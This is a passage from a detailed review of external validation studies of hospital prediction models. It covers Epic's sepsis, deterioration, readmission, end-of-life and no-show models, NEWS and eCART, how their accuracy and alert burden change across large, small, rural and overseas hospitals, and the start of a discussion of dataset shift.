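Children are a harder test for sepsis alerts because sepsis is much rarer among them. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) followed a model at two emergency departments of a large children's health system from January 2021 to April 2024. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and the staff then met briefly to decide whether to treat for sepsis. After the health system introduced the model, 0.34% of visits (1,114 of 331,061) involved sepsis.

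At that rate, even a good model produces mostly false alarms. A model with the 60% sensitivity and 96% specificity that Epic's version 2 had at MetroHealth would have a PPV of only about 5%, so staff would have to assess roughly 20 children to find one with sepsis.

The vendor's model performed substantially worse than the vendor had reported. The researchers evaluated it using the alert threshold and timing used in practice, and this stricter method may explain part of the drop, as it did in the adult studies. They also blame local workflows, documentation habits and differences between patients, but do not measure how much each contributed.

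Care nevertheless became faster. The average time to the first dose of fluids fell by about 17 minutes, and the time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, although the second change was borderline statistically significant. The study compared care before and after the model was introduced and had no comparison group of similar hospitals without it, so the new meetings or other changes in sepsis care over those three years could have produced some or all of the improvement.

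## Do deterioration scores and other hospital risk scores transfer any better?

Deterioration scores are easier to judge than sepsis models in one respect. Researchers disagree about when sepsis begins, but a hospital's records show when a patient died or moved to intensive care. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes one such score, the Epic Deterioration Index, as a regression formula that turns 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023), Epic trained it to predict death within 38 hours or an escalation of care within 12 hours, meaning a transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response or cardiac arrest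 team.

### An outcome that is partly a decision

Death is the same event at every hospital, but a transfer to intensive care depends on someone's decision. Suppose a man with pneumonia needs more and more oxygen. One hospital has a free intensive care bed and moves him there, while another keeps him on the ward with extra nursing, and he recovers in both cases. A score of 60 from the index would count as a correct warning at the first hospital and a false alarm at the second.

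Hospitals do differ this much in whom they admit to intensive care. *Risk of Death Influences Regional Variation in Intensive Care Unit Admission Rates*, a study of elderly Americans, found that admission rates varied widely between regions, and that measured severity of illness did not explain the differences. Region mattered most for patients at moderate risk of death, for whom the decision is presumably least clear. *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* found that bed availability also matters. Units that usually had free beds admitted younger patients than units where beds were scarce, and more patients who were either only mildly ill or extremely ill. Across the 546 Japanese hospitals in *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission*, the share of ventilated patients who went to intensive care ranged from 0 to 100%, mainly because 63% of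 the hospitals had no intensive care beds.

A small American hospital without intensive care transfers its sickest patients to other hospitals. Its records may list these transfers as discharges, so a deterioration score's correct warnings will look like false alarms unless the hospital counts the transfers as deterioration.

Researchers also count different events as deterioration. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* (Steitz, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), two-thirds of the deterioration events at Vanderbilt's hospital in Tennessee were rapid response calls. Byrd's team in Minnesota could not count these calls because their record system did not store them in a usable form, so they used transfer to intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death.

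### An average close to the vendor's figure

On average, the index has held up much better than version 1 of the sepsis model, whose pooled AUROC was 0.65. Patel and colleagues combined seven studies of the index with 542,983 patients and found an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests at three sites. Individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The lowest came from *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* (Mu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022), which covers only 500 patients with COVID-19. Without the groups made up solely of COVID-19 patients, the range is 0.72 to 0.85.

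Of the 15 results in the average, 11 come from the University of Michigan or Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut, so the average covers fewer places than the number of results suggests.

The close match with Epic's figure also depends partly on how the scores were counted. Epic first tested the index using one score per hospital stay and got 0.80. In late 2022 it switched to counting every score, because this "more accurately represents the experience clinicians have when using the model", and its figure fell to 0.71, as Byrd and colleagues report. The outside studies use a mix of methods, so their average is not strictly comparable with either number.

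### Eight hospitals in Minnesota

The pooled average leaves out the test by Byrd and colleagues, although six of its eight hospitals were community hospitals and three were rural. The index ran during 13,918 hospital stays in early 2021 with its scores hidden, so nobody could act on them and change the outcome.

The AUROC was 0.76 when the researchers counted every score, but 0.69 when they counted only the highest score of each stay. The 0.69 is lower than any result in Patel's pool except the 0.63. In Epic's tests and the Boston sepsis study, by contrast, counting by stay gave the higher AUROC. The Minnesota result probably differs because patients who deteriorated there had about as long to reach a high score as those who didn't. The first group deteriorated after a median of 68 hours, and the others stayed for a median of three days, so the AUROC wasn't raised by patients who went home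 within hours.

The index's predicted risks were consistently too high, and no threshold worked well. At a threshold of 37.4, half of the scores that preceded a deterioration within 12 hours would have triggered a warning, but staff would have had to check 48 warnings to find one that was correct. Raising the threshold to 68.3 would have reduced that to 10 warnings, but only 8% of the scores that preceded a deterioration would have triggered one.

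The researchers also read the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated. They judged 39 of 43 events clearly or probably not preventable, mostly because staff already knew the patient was critically ill or had moved the patient for closer monitoring. The sample is small, but it suggests that staff would have learned nothing new even from some correct alerts.

Sensitivity for American Indian and Alaska Native patients was about two-thirds of that for white patients. Only 33 of their stays involved deterioration, so chance could explain much of the gap. Byrd and colleagues add that the hospitals may have moved white patients to intensive care sooner than equally ill American Indian patients, which would make even a fair model look biased. The study reports accuracy only for the eight hospitals combined, so readers can't tell whether the index did worse at the rural ones.

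### Flint and Ann Arbor

The best evidence that the index can transfer well comes from Michigan. *External Validation and Comparison of a General Ward Deterioration Index* (Cummings, Blackmer and colleagues, 2023) compared the University of Michigan's medical centre in Ann Arbor with Hurley Medical Center, a community hospital in Flint. At Hurley, 49% of patients were not white, compared with 20% at the university. Deterioration occurred in 2.5% of stays at Hurley and 4.5% at the university. For 9 of 52 measures, the share of missing values differed between the hospitals by more than five percentage points. Yet Patel and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.83 for the index at both hospitals.

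Even with the same AUROC at both hospitals, the index would give staff in Flint more false alarms for each correct alert. If its sensitivity were 50% and its specificity 91% at both, its PPV would be about 21% in Ann Arbor but 12% in Flint, because a smaller share of patients in Flint deteriorate.

The study's main purpose was to test PICTURE, the university's own deterioration model. PICTURE had AUROCs of 0.870 in Ann Arbor and 0.875 in Flint, and outperformed the Epic index at both. Several of the researchers have filed patents on PICTURE, so an independent team should confirm its advantage, but they had no obvious reason to overstate the Epic index's performance. The larger limitation is that Hurley, the Flint hospital, resembles the Ann Arbor hospital in ways that a 25-bed hospital may not. Hurley has 443 beds and uses Epic's record software, as the university does, according to Michigan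 Medicine, the university's health system.

### Seven campuses and a score that nurses can add up

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the same patients, using 362,926 stays at seven campuses of Yale New Haven Health between 2019 and 2023. The study counted a score as correct if the patient died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care within 24 hours.

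One of the rivals was the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), developed by Britain's Royal College of Physicians. A nurse can work it out on paper by giving each vital sign points for how abnormal it is and adding them up. For example, a patient scores 5, the usual threshold for moderate risk, with 22 breaths a minute (2 points), an oxygen saturation of 93% (2 points), a pulse of 104 (1 point) and otherwise normal vital signs. A score of 7 means high risk. Another rival, eCART, is a machine-learning model that uses dozens more inputs, including trends over the past day.

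| Campus | Stays | Median age | Moved from ward to intensive care | Died | AUROC, Epic index | AUROC, NEWS | AUROC, eCART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63,783 | 64 | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.903 |
| B | 32,352 | 65 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.931 |
| C | 40,562 | 66 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 0.784 | 0.796 | 0.881 |
| D | 10,130 | 72 | 5.1% | 2.1% | 0.773 | 0.798 | 0.871 |
| E | 62,457 | 66 | 2.9% | 1.7% | 0.800 | 0.831 | 0.885 |
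| F | 10,944 | 73 | 5.5% | 3.0% | 0.727 | 0.784 | 0.866 |
| G | 142,698 | 61 | 4.1% | 1.8% | 0.814 | 0.828 | 0.894 |
| All | 362,926 | 64 | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.808 | 0.829 | 0.895 |

NEWS did better than the Epic index at every campus. The gap was small at most campuses but large at campus F, where the index did no better than MEWS, an even simpler score with an AUROC of 0.736.

All three scores in the table tended to do worse at campuses that moved more patients to intensive care. Campuses B and D had the same death rate, but D moved patients to intensive care four times as often. A campus that transfers patients readily will transfer many who are only moderately ill, and they are harder for any score to distinguish from the patients who stay on the ward. The campuses' patients also differ in age and illness, so this can't be the whole explanation. The two campuses with the fewest stays, D and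 F, had the index's lowest AUROCs, but they also had the oldest patients and the highest transfer rates.

With a higher alert threshold, a hospital gets fewer alerts but misses more patients who deteriorate. In the earlier example from Edelson and colleagues, raising the index's threshold from 41 to 54 roughly halved sensitivity and more than doubled PPV when each score was counted separately. Counted by stay, the lower threshold set off at least one alert for a third of all patients and caught 82% of those who deteriorated, while the higher one set off alerts for 10% and caught 54%. The typical warning time fell from 31 hours to one, partly because the researchers counted a missed case as zero hours. At its high-risk threshold of 7, NEWS flagged 1.8% of scores, the same share as the index at 54, but its sensitivity was higher (31% versus 24%) and its typical warning time was longer (eight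 hours versus one).

eCART was clearly the most accurate, but one of the researchers' affiliations is AgileMD, the company that sells it. They had no such interest in NEWS, though a poor result for Epic's index would suit a competitor. The index's scores were also live, and at four campuses they sent alerts to the rapid response nurses, which may have changed some outcomes. Edelson and colleagues found similar results at the campuses without these alerts. They also acknowledge that in earlier studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt the index appeared to do better than NEWS. At Vanderbilt, staff who had seen a high score may have been more likely to call the rapid response team, and the study counted those calls as deterioration.

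### What a hospital without data scientists could use

In a more recent test at more hospitals, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) ran eCART on live data from 205,946 admissions to 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island, none of which had supplied its training data. eCART had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for NEWS. Both did worst in the health system that seems to have recorded breathing rates least often. This team, too, has ties to AgileMD, but the study suggests that a good machine-learning model can keep its lead over NEWS at new hospitals.

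The practical value of that lead is less clear. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a 2025 preprint on 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals, compared NEWS with a machine-learning model that also used laboratory results and medical history. The model's AUROC for death within 24 hours was 0.93, against 0.90 for NEWS. But its gain in net benefit, a measure that credits correct warnings and subtracts a penalty for false alarms, was equivalent to at most 1.8 more correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients. The advantage looked bigger at Yale New Haven, where eCART at the moderate-risk thresholds caught almost as many deteriorations as NEWS while setting off alerts for 41,540 fewer patients. The two findings are compatible because the Danish study counted only deaths, which are rare, while most of the events at Yale New Haven were transfers.

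For a hospital that can't retrain or monitor a machine-learning model, NEWS is a reasonable default. Its formula and thresholds are public, it needs no training data, and staff can check any score by hand. It also relies only on vital signs, which may reduce accuracy less than one would expect. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) found that restricting a model to vital signs hurt its predictions of intensive care transfers less than its predictions of death.

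NEWS still needs local testing, since its AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 even within one health system. At a threshold of 5, it would have set off alerts for 32% of patients there, which a ward with two nurses at night may be unable to handle. According to *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, systematic reviews and randomized trials have found no clear clinical benefit from NEWS or other early warning scores. Deaths among high-risk patients fell at 11 New Jersey hospitals after they tied the Epic index to automatic rapid response calls, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*.

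### Readmissions, deaths within a year and missed appointments

Patel and colleagues also collected outside tests of Epic's other models.

| Epic model | What it predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Range of outside results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care mortality | Death in hospital | 0.90 | 0.89 | One site |
| Deterioration Index | Escalation of care or death | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
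| Readmission | Unplanned return within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End-of-life index | Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| No-show | Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The readmission model was mediocre to begin with and performed only slightly worse elsewhere. Its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76 at three hospitals in the Duke system, highest at the one with the fewest admissions, and 0.71 in an urban safety-net population at Denver Health. But among 467 people receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, a group unlike ordinary inpatients, its AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing.

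The end-of-life index's performance fell much further, but mainly because of who the patients were. Two of the three outside studies covered only people with cancer, and those two found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, explain that the index does not use cancer stage because hospitals often don't record it in a form the software can read. Their patients all had metastatic cancer, so there was also less variation among them for the index to detect.

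The third study covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older in the southeastern United States. The AUROC was 0.82, and Epic's thresholds worked roughly as intended. Epic had chosen a threshold of 15 to identify about half of the people who would die within a year, and that threshold identified 57% of them. Epic had chosen a threshold of 45 to give a PPV of 25%, and the PPV was 22%.

Models that predict missed appointments fail to transfer more clearly. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, report that more than 142 organizations use Epic's no-show model. They tested it on 92,457 primary care patients at JPS Health Network, a safety-net system in Fort Worth, Texas, and found an AUROC of 0.58, compared with Epic's 0.77. Mason, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *No-show Prediction Model Performance Among People With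 HIV*, found an AUROC of 0.65 at an academic medical centre. Whether someone turns up can depend on bus routes, shift work and how the clinic sends reminders, and a model trained elsewhere has little chance to learn these local factors. The estimates may still help with planning. *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show* reports a strong correlation between estimated and actual no-shows in a safety-net setting. A clinic can use a roughly correct average to decide how many extra patients to book, even if it can't tell which ones will miss their appointments.

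The models whose performance dropped most on comparable patients predict sepsis and missed appointments. Whether a patient counts as having sepsis depends on the definition used and on what doctors order, and missed appointments depend on local circumstances. Death in hospital seems to be the easiest outcome to predict in a new place. In Minnesota, the Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 for death, whether the researchers looked 3 hours ahead or 72. For transfers to intensive care, it fell from 0.78 at 3 hours to 0.68 at 72. Transfers may be fairly predictable at short range because doctors base the decision on the same breathing rates and oxygen levels that go into the score. Two or three days ahead, those signs may not have changed yet, and it may be too early to know whether a bed will be free.

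## Are models less accurate at small hospitals in particular?

Most of the hospitals in these tests are far larger than the typical American hospital, and there is little evidence that models do even worse at small ones. Small hospitals can expect more false alarms for each true case if sepsis and other serious outcomes are rarer there. But in the most direct test so far, models did not rank patients by risk less accurately at small hospitals.

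### One sepsis model at nine hospitals

That test took place at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system with two academic medical centres, five community hospitals and two critical access hospitals, all using the same record software. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, published in April 2026, evaluated version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 adult encounters between March and August 2024. The health system's researchers had already retrained the model on about 250,000 encounters from across the system to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. Clinicians couldn't see the scores, so the model couldn't affect treatment.

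The table gives the results for Sepsis-3. They use each encounter's highest score before sepsis began, or before discharge if there was no sepsis. The last column divides the AUPRC by the sepsis rate, which is the AUPRC expected by chance.

| Hospital type | Encounters | Sepsis cases | Sepsis rate | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 85,513 | 3,354 | 3.9% | 0.88 | 0.25 | 6 |
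| Community | 101,766 | 2,376 | 2.3% | 0.90 | 0.23 | 10 |
| Critical access | 11,215 | 102 | 0.9% | 0.89 | 0.12 | 13 |

The AUROC was nearly the same at all three types of hospital, although the figure for critical access hospitals rests on only 102 cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.92. The AUPRC was half as high at the critical access hospitals (0.12) as at the academic centres (0.25), but chance level was also lower (0.009 instead of 0.039). The critical access figure is therefore the larger multiple of chance, and the lower AUPRC alone doesn't show that the model failed there.

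A higher ratio of AUPRC to chance doesn't mean the model is better at the small hospitals, because the maximum possible ratio is higher where sepsis is rare. A perfect model has an AUPRC of 1 everywhere, which is about 25 times chance at the academic centres and 110 times chance at the critical access hospitals. The most likely explanation is that the model ranked patients about equally well everywhere, and the AUPRC fell at the small hospitals because sepsis was rarer there.

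The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers used only scores from before doctors had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, so the scores did not just reflect treatment that had already begun. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

### Twelve checks instead of three or four

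Staff experience the lower sepsis rate as a lower PPV, which follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all patients who have sepsis and set off an alert. The denominator adds the share who set off an alert without having sepsis.

Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 94%, as version 2 did at Emory. Mass General Brigham's results were close to this, since its PPV of 20% at the same sensitivity implies a specificity of about 93%. For every 1,000 patients, the three sepsis rates in the table above would then give these results:

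| Sepsis rate | Cases | Cases flagged | False alarms | PPV | Checks per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 39 | 23 | 58 | 29% | 3.5 |
| 2.3% | 23 | 14 | 59 | 19% | 5.2 |
| 0.9% | 9 | 5 | 59 | 8% | 12 |

As sepsis becomes rarer, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all patients are free of sepsis at each of these rates. There are fewer true cases, so there are more false alarms for each one.

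The two critical access hospitals each saw an average of 33 patients a day. At the rates in the last row, each would get about two alerts a day but only one correct alert every five or six days, so a nurse there could work for weeks without seeing a correct one. An academic centre with about 250 patients a day would get about 21 alerts a day, six of them correct.

The difference is larger at a more sensitive threshold. The Mass General Brigham researchers identified a score of 9 as the best balance, which caught 82% of cases but also flagged 19% of patients without sepsis. Across the whole system, staff would have had to check about nine patients for each true case. If the same sensitivity and specificity held at every hospital, they would have to check about seven patients per true case at the academic centres and 27 at the critical access hospitals.

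Specificity may be higher at a small hospital, however, because patients without sepsis are probably less ill there, so fewer of them should reach a high score. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, specificity at 60% sensitivity was higher at the two with the least sepsis than at the other two. At a sepsis rate of 0.9%, raising the specificity from 94% to 96% would raise the PPV from 8% to 12%. Matching the academic centres' PPV of 29% would require a specificity of 98.7%. A hospital could reach that specificity by raising the alert threshold, but it would then miss more cases.

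### The same hospitals under three definitions

The Mass General Brigham researchers repeated the test with two other definitions of sepsis. SEP-1 is the basis of Medicare's quality reporting, and their version requires at least two signs of inflammation plus organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed for surveillance, requires a blood culture, organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment.

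| Hospital type | AUROC, Sepsis-3 | AUROC, SEP-1 | AUROC, Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 0.88 (3,354 cases) | 0.93 (1,177 cases) | 0.82 (2,427 cases) |
| Community | 0.90 (2,376 cases) | 0.94 (1,170 cases) | 0.87 (1,423 cases) |
| Critical access | 0.89 (102 cases) | 0.97 (19 cases) | 0.89 (31 cases) |

Under all three definitions, the AUROC was at least as high at the critical access hospitals as at the academic centres. It was highest under SEP-1 at every type of hospital, even though the model was trained to predict Sepsis-3. This may be because SEP-1 requires signs such as a fast pulse or a fever, which are direct inputs to the model.

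The choice of sepsis definition had a larger effect on the small hospitals' AUPRC, which was 0.12 under Sepsis-3, 0.10 under SEP-1 and 0.03 under the CDC's definition. The model, patients and scores were the same each time, so a difference between 0.12 at one hospital and 0.03 at another could come entirely from their using different definitions.

Switching from Sepsis-3 to the CDC's definition also removed 70% of cases at the critical access hospitals, compared with 28% at the academic centres. The researchers don't discuss this, but transfers may explain much of the difference. A patient whom a small hospital stabilises and sends elsewhere will not complete a course of antibiotics there. Across the system, 374 patients who left the emergency department without being admitted met the Sepsis-3 definition, but only six met the CDC's. A small hospital that uses the CDC's definition may therefore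 fail to count many of the patients an alert is meant to find.

### Why equal AUROCs can hide a difference

The AUROC of 0.89 depends heavily on patients who were unlikely to have sepsis. In about 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham, the patient left the emergency department without being admitted to that hospital, and only 0.3% of these encounters involved sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75.

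The critical access hospitals probably had a mix of patients that was easier to rank than the academic centres' mix. If so, the model should have had a higher AUROC there, but under Sepsis-3 it was about the same. The model may therefore have ranked comparable patients slightly less well at the small hospitals. The study gives no AUROC for admitted patients by type of hospital, and 102 cases would have been too few to measure one precisely. The figures also count each encounter once, which Tuttle and colleagues showed can make a model look more accurate than it is.

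Mass General Brigham's critical access hospitals also had advantages that most others lack. The model had almost certainly been trained on data from some of their patients. If these hospitals made up the same share of the training data as of the test data, about 6%, they contributed about 14,000 encounters. The health system's staff matched each model input to the way its hospitals record data, and checked a sample of patient records to confirm that the sepsis definitions worked as intended. An independent hospital of the same size would need nearly three years to collect the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends for retraining. It would probably run the model as supplied, or still be using version 1.

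The result therefore shows that small size alone doesn't prevent a model from ranking patients well, but it may not apply to small hospitals that aren't part of a large health system.

### Sicker patients are harder to rank

In the sepsis studies, accuracy more often falls as patients get sicker than as hospitals get smaller, which suggests that small hospitals are not the main problem. In a letter on nine networked hospitals, researchers reported this pattern and concluded that sepsis models "may be most useful at lower-acuity hospitals", according to University of Michigan IHPI. Wong and colleagues similarly found that version 2 did worse at the two academic centres, where cases are more complex, than at the other two health systems.

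They suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that begins in hospital. At the two academic centres, 39% and 44% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at the safety-net hospital and 72% at Emory. A patient who comes in from home with a fever and low blood pressure stands out among people with minor complaints, whereas one who develops sepsis two weeks after a transplant may have had abnormal readings all along.

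The same pattern appears within a single health system. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.95 among emergency patients whom triage nurses classed as less urgent, 0.88 among urgent patients, 0.86 among emergent ones and 0.74 among those who needed care immediately. When the researchers scored individual predictions over the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a study of one institution, found that about 95% of the clinical variables differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care, which helps explain the pattern. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how much information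 the variables carry.

Patient groups that are scarce in the data do not necessarily have a lower AUROC either. Black patients accounted for 12% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham, and the model's AUROC was 0.92 for them and 0.88 for white patients. Here too, the group with less sepsis had the higher AUROC, so the difference reflects who came to hospital more than it reflects fairness.

All this is evidence against a simple rule that models are less accurate at small hospitals. Models may even rank patients by risk more accurately at a hospital that sends its most complex patients elsewhere. Their PPV will not necessarily be higher there, because the lower sepsis rate reduces it. The letter's description of the models as "most useful" at such hospitals is therefore true of ranking but may not be true of the alerts that staff receive.

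A small hospital's patients are also not always easy to rank by risk. A rural hospital with many frail, elderly inpatients could be more like the two smallest Yale New Haven campuses, where the Epic Deterioration Index did worst, than like a suburban emergency department.

### Two rural hospitals in Tennessee

*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, March 2026) is one of the few studies to report results for individual rural hospitals. It tested how well the LACE+ index predicted unplanned readmissions at an urban academic centre and two smaller hospitals in mostly rural communities, all in one network in Middle Tennessee. LACE+ scores a patient's risk of dying or returning to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days of discharge.

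| Hospital | Predictions, 2021 to 2024 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Urban academic centre | 173,043 | 0.63 |
| Larger rural site | 14,235 | 0.68 |
| Smaller rural site | 4,299 | 0.56 |

The index performed better at one of the two rural hospitals than at the academic centre, and worse at the other. Testing it at only one rural hospital would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. The paper's confidence intervals are so narrow that they disappear when rounded, which is implausible for a hospital with 4,299 predictions, so the exact gap in performance is less certain than the intervals suggest.

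Calibration followed size more closely. When Brown and colleagues adjusted the predicted risks to fit the academic centre's patients, the predictions fitted both rural hospitals less well. Pooling the data from all three hospitals hardly helped, because the academic centre supplied 88% to 97% of the records, so the pooled adjustment was almost the same as the one based on the centre alone. A model shared across a large hospital system may therefore not suit its smallest members. The same could have happened at Mass General Brigham, where the model's calibration was relatively poor overall and isn't broken down by type of hospital in the main results.

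The paper also includes a test that comes closer to isolating size. Brown and colleagues used intensive care records from 2014 and 2015 from a database of 208 American hospitals. In each region, they trained a model on patients at hospitals with more than 500 beds to predict death in intensive care, then tested it on the next year's patients at those hospitals and at three groups of smaller ones. In the South, the AUROC was 0.85 at the large hospitals and 0.84 or 0.85 in the smaller groups. In the Northeast, it was 0.81 at the large hospitals and 0.79 to 0.81 in the smaller groups.

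Ranking therefore barely worsened as hospitals got smaller. Calibration was less consistent. In the Northeast, it was worse in all three groups of smaller hospitals than in the large hospitals, while in the South it was worse in two and better in one. These results are the best direct evidence that bed count alone makes little difference to AUROC, but the outcome and setting both favoured good performance. Death is relatively easy to predict, and every hospital in the database had an intensive care unit, which many of the smallest hospitals lack.

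Another recent paper, *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*, describes models trained on 169,807 patients at two medical centres to predict cardiac arrest, mechanical ventilation or a move to intensive care within 48 hours of admission. The AUROC fell modestly, from 0.87 to 0.82, when the models were tested at a regional teaching hospital. This was a different type of hospital, but with 54,515 patients in the test, it was not a small one.

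### What rural research has covered

Few studies have tested whether models are less accurate at small hospitals. Brown and Davis (2025), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, searched for research published from January 2010 to April 2025 on building, testing or using AI in rural American health care. Of 2,601 distinct records, only 26 met their criteria. Fourteen dealt with predictive models, 12 with data systems and research infrastructure, and none with generative AI.

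Only four of the 14 studies of predictive models covered any part of deployment, and only one, on massive blood transfusions after injury, tested a model on patients from a different place. The other subjects included readmission, premature birth, prediabetes and length of stay after joint replacement. None of the 14 tested a model for sepsis or deterioration on a ward, the two uses for which hospitals most need local evidence.

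The review offers some evidence that models do worse in rural places. Brown and Davis report that where studies found a statistically significant difference, the models did better for urban populations. But only two studies compared rural and urban results directly, and both concerned COVID-19. One was about predicting which counties would see more infections, and the other was about predicting how much health care infected patients would use. Neither provides much evidence about how accurate an alert on a hospital ward would be.

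A search for rural studies will also miss some relevant evidence. Brown and Davis included research presented as rural, but a large study may report results for critical access hospitals in a single row of a table, as the Mass General Brigham study does. *Representation of Rural Older Adults in AI for Health Research* reports a similar problem. Adding "rural" to the searches often returned nothing, so the reviewers looked for rural populations by reading titles and abstracts. Of the 23 studies they reviewed, nearly half came from China and most focused on urban patients.

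Studies are scarce partly because small hospitals struggle to conduct them. Half of the papers in Brown and Davis's review reported too little reliable data as a difficulty, and eight reported a lack of data science expertise. The hospitals least able to test a model are also the least likely to appear in research on how well it works, so published results probably come from the better-equipped small hospitals.

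### From Oxford to Vietnam

Moving a model from a rich country to a poorer one tests it under larger differences. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024) trained a model on patients in Oxford to detect COVID-19 from the vital signs and blood tests recorded when a patient arrives. They then tested it at four British hospital groups and at two infectious disease hospitals in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi.

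The Vietnamese hospitals' database lacked some of the model's inputs, so the researchers first restricted the model to inputs that both countries recorded. This alone lowered its AUROC on later Oxford patients from about 0.87 to about 0.79. The restricted model had AUROCs of roughly 0.76 to 0.82 across the British groups, but only 0.58 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 in Hanoi.

This failure would not have been apparent from the PPV alone. In Ho Chi Minh City the model flagged 91% of patients with COVID-19, but also 86% of those without it. Its PPV was still about 76%, because 75% of the patients had the disease. A doctor who assumed that every patient had COVID-19 would have been right almost as often. PPV depends on how common the outcome is, so even a useful model can have a low PPV where the outcome is rare, as at the critical access hospitals.

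The two hospitals differed from the British ones in their patients as well as their resources. Both took mainly severe cases by referral, and the study used patients from their intensive care units. Most of the patients without COVID-19 had other infections, such as bacterial pneumonia, which are harder to distinguish from COVID-19 than an injury is. The British data included everyone admitted through emergency departments. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of changing country from the effect of having much sicker patients, who are also difficult to rank in Boston and Michigan.

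Yang and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by adjusting the Oxford model with data from some of the Ho Chi Minh City patients. Its AUROC rose to 0.71 on later patients there and to 0.65 in Hanoi. Models that they built from scratch at each hospital reached only 0.66 on that hospital's later patients. These models were limited by having well under a thousand patients to learn from. But even they did so much worse than the Oxford model did in Britain that much of the original gap probably arose because the task was harder at these hospitals, and would have remained wherever the model had been built.

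## How do differences in patients, records and measurements make a model fail?

The data from Vietnam differed from the data used to build the Oxford model in several ways at once, in both the patients and the records. Researchers call any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on "dataset shift". They can't tell from a lower AUROC alone which difference caused the drop.

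Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that hospitals should expect models to do worse at new sites. A hospital's patients, machines and habits can affect a model only through the data, so each failure must come from some difference between the original data and the new site's data. Developers can prevent some of these differences, such as by defining the outcome the same way everywhere. Others arise from how hospitals produce records. Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures which kind matters more, though they think the second kind causes many failures.

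In 1961, Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere. By 1981, Tim de Dombal doubted that a diagnostic program built at one site could ever work at others, because large surveys had shown how much diseases and their symptoms vary from place to place.

### Different patients

Statisticians describe these shifts using X for a model's inputs, such as age, pulse and laboratory results, and Y for the outcome, such as sepsis. P(X) is how common each combination of inputs is, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(Y given X) is the risk for a patient with particular inputs. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard names for a change in each of these. The last two columns of the table follow from the definitions.

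| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of patients | The risk for given inputs | AUROC can rise or fall, depending on how alike the patients are | Unharmed if the model had the right risk for every kind of patient |
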